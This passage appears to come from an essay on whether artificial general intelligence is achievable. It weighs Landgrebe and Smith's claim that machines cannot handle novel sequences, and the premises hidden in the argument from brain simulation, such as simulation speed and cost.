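They also predict that renewed tests will show that machines can't handle sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. With only ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-word sentences, so many of the longer questions people ask a language model must be new to it, and models often answer them sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith may mean situations that differ from the training data in some deeper way, but to test that, they would have to say in advance which situations those are.

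The success of current AI systems weakens the assumption that broad abilities require a brain-like design, but it does not prove that such systems will ever match people at every intellectual task.

### What the argument from brain simulation still assumes

Defenders of AGI also leave out premises. The argument from brain simulation shows at most that a computer could have human intelligence in principle, and van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Even the in-principle conclusion assumes that the brain's abilities don't require any non-computable process.

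To show that people could build AGI in practice by simulating a brain, a defender must also assume that some simplified description of the brain preserves its abilities, and that researchers can measure everything the description needs. The simulation must run fast enough to be useful as well. If an hour of computing produced one second of brain activity, the simulation would take ten hours to answer a question that a person answers in ten seconds. If it started as a newborn brain instead of a copy of an adult's, simulating twenty years of growing up would take 72,000 years.

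A forecast that AGI will arrive needs still more, because someone has to pay for the work and nobody must stop it.

The argument from brain simulation also gives little support to any other route to AGI. The brain is a physical system, so it shows that some arrangement of matter can have general intelligence. That isn't enough to conclude, as some people do, that language models will become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough. It remains open whether a network trained mainly on text can have general intelligence, and whether anyone can afford to make one large enough. Evidence for that has to come from what these systems do, including how well they handle work that nobody could have prepared them for.
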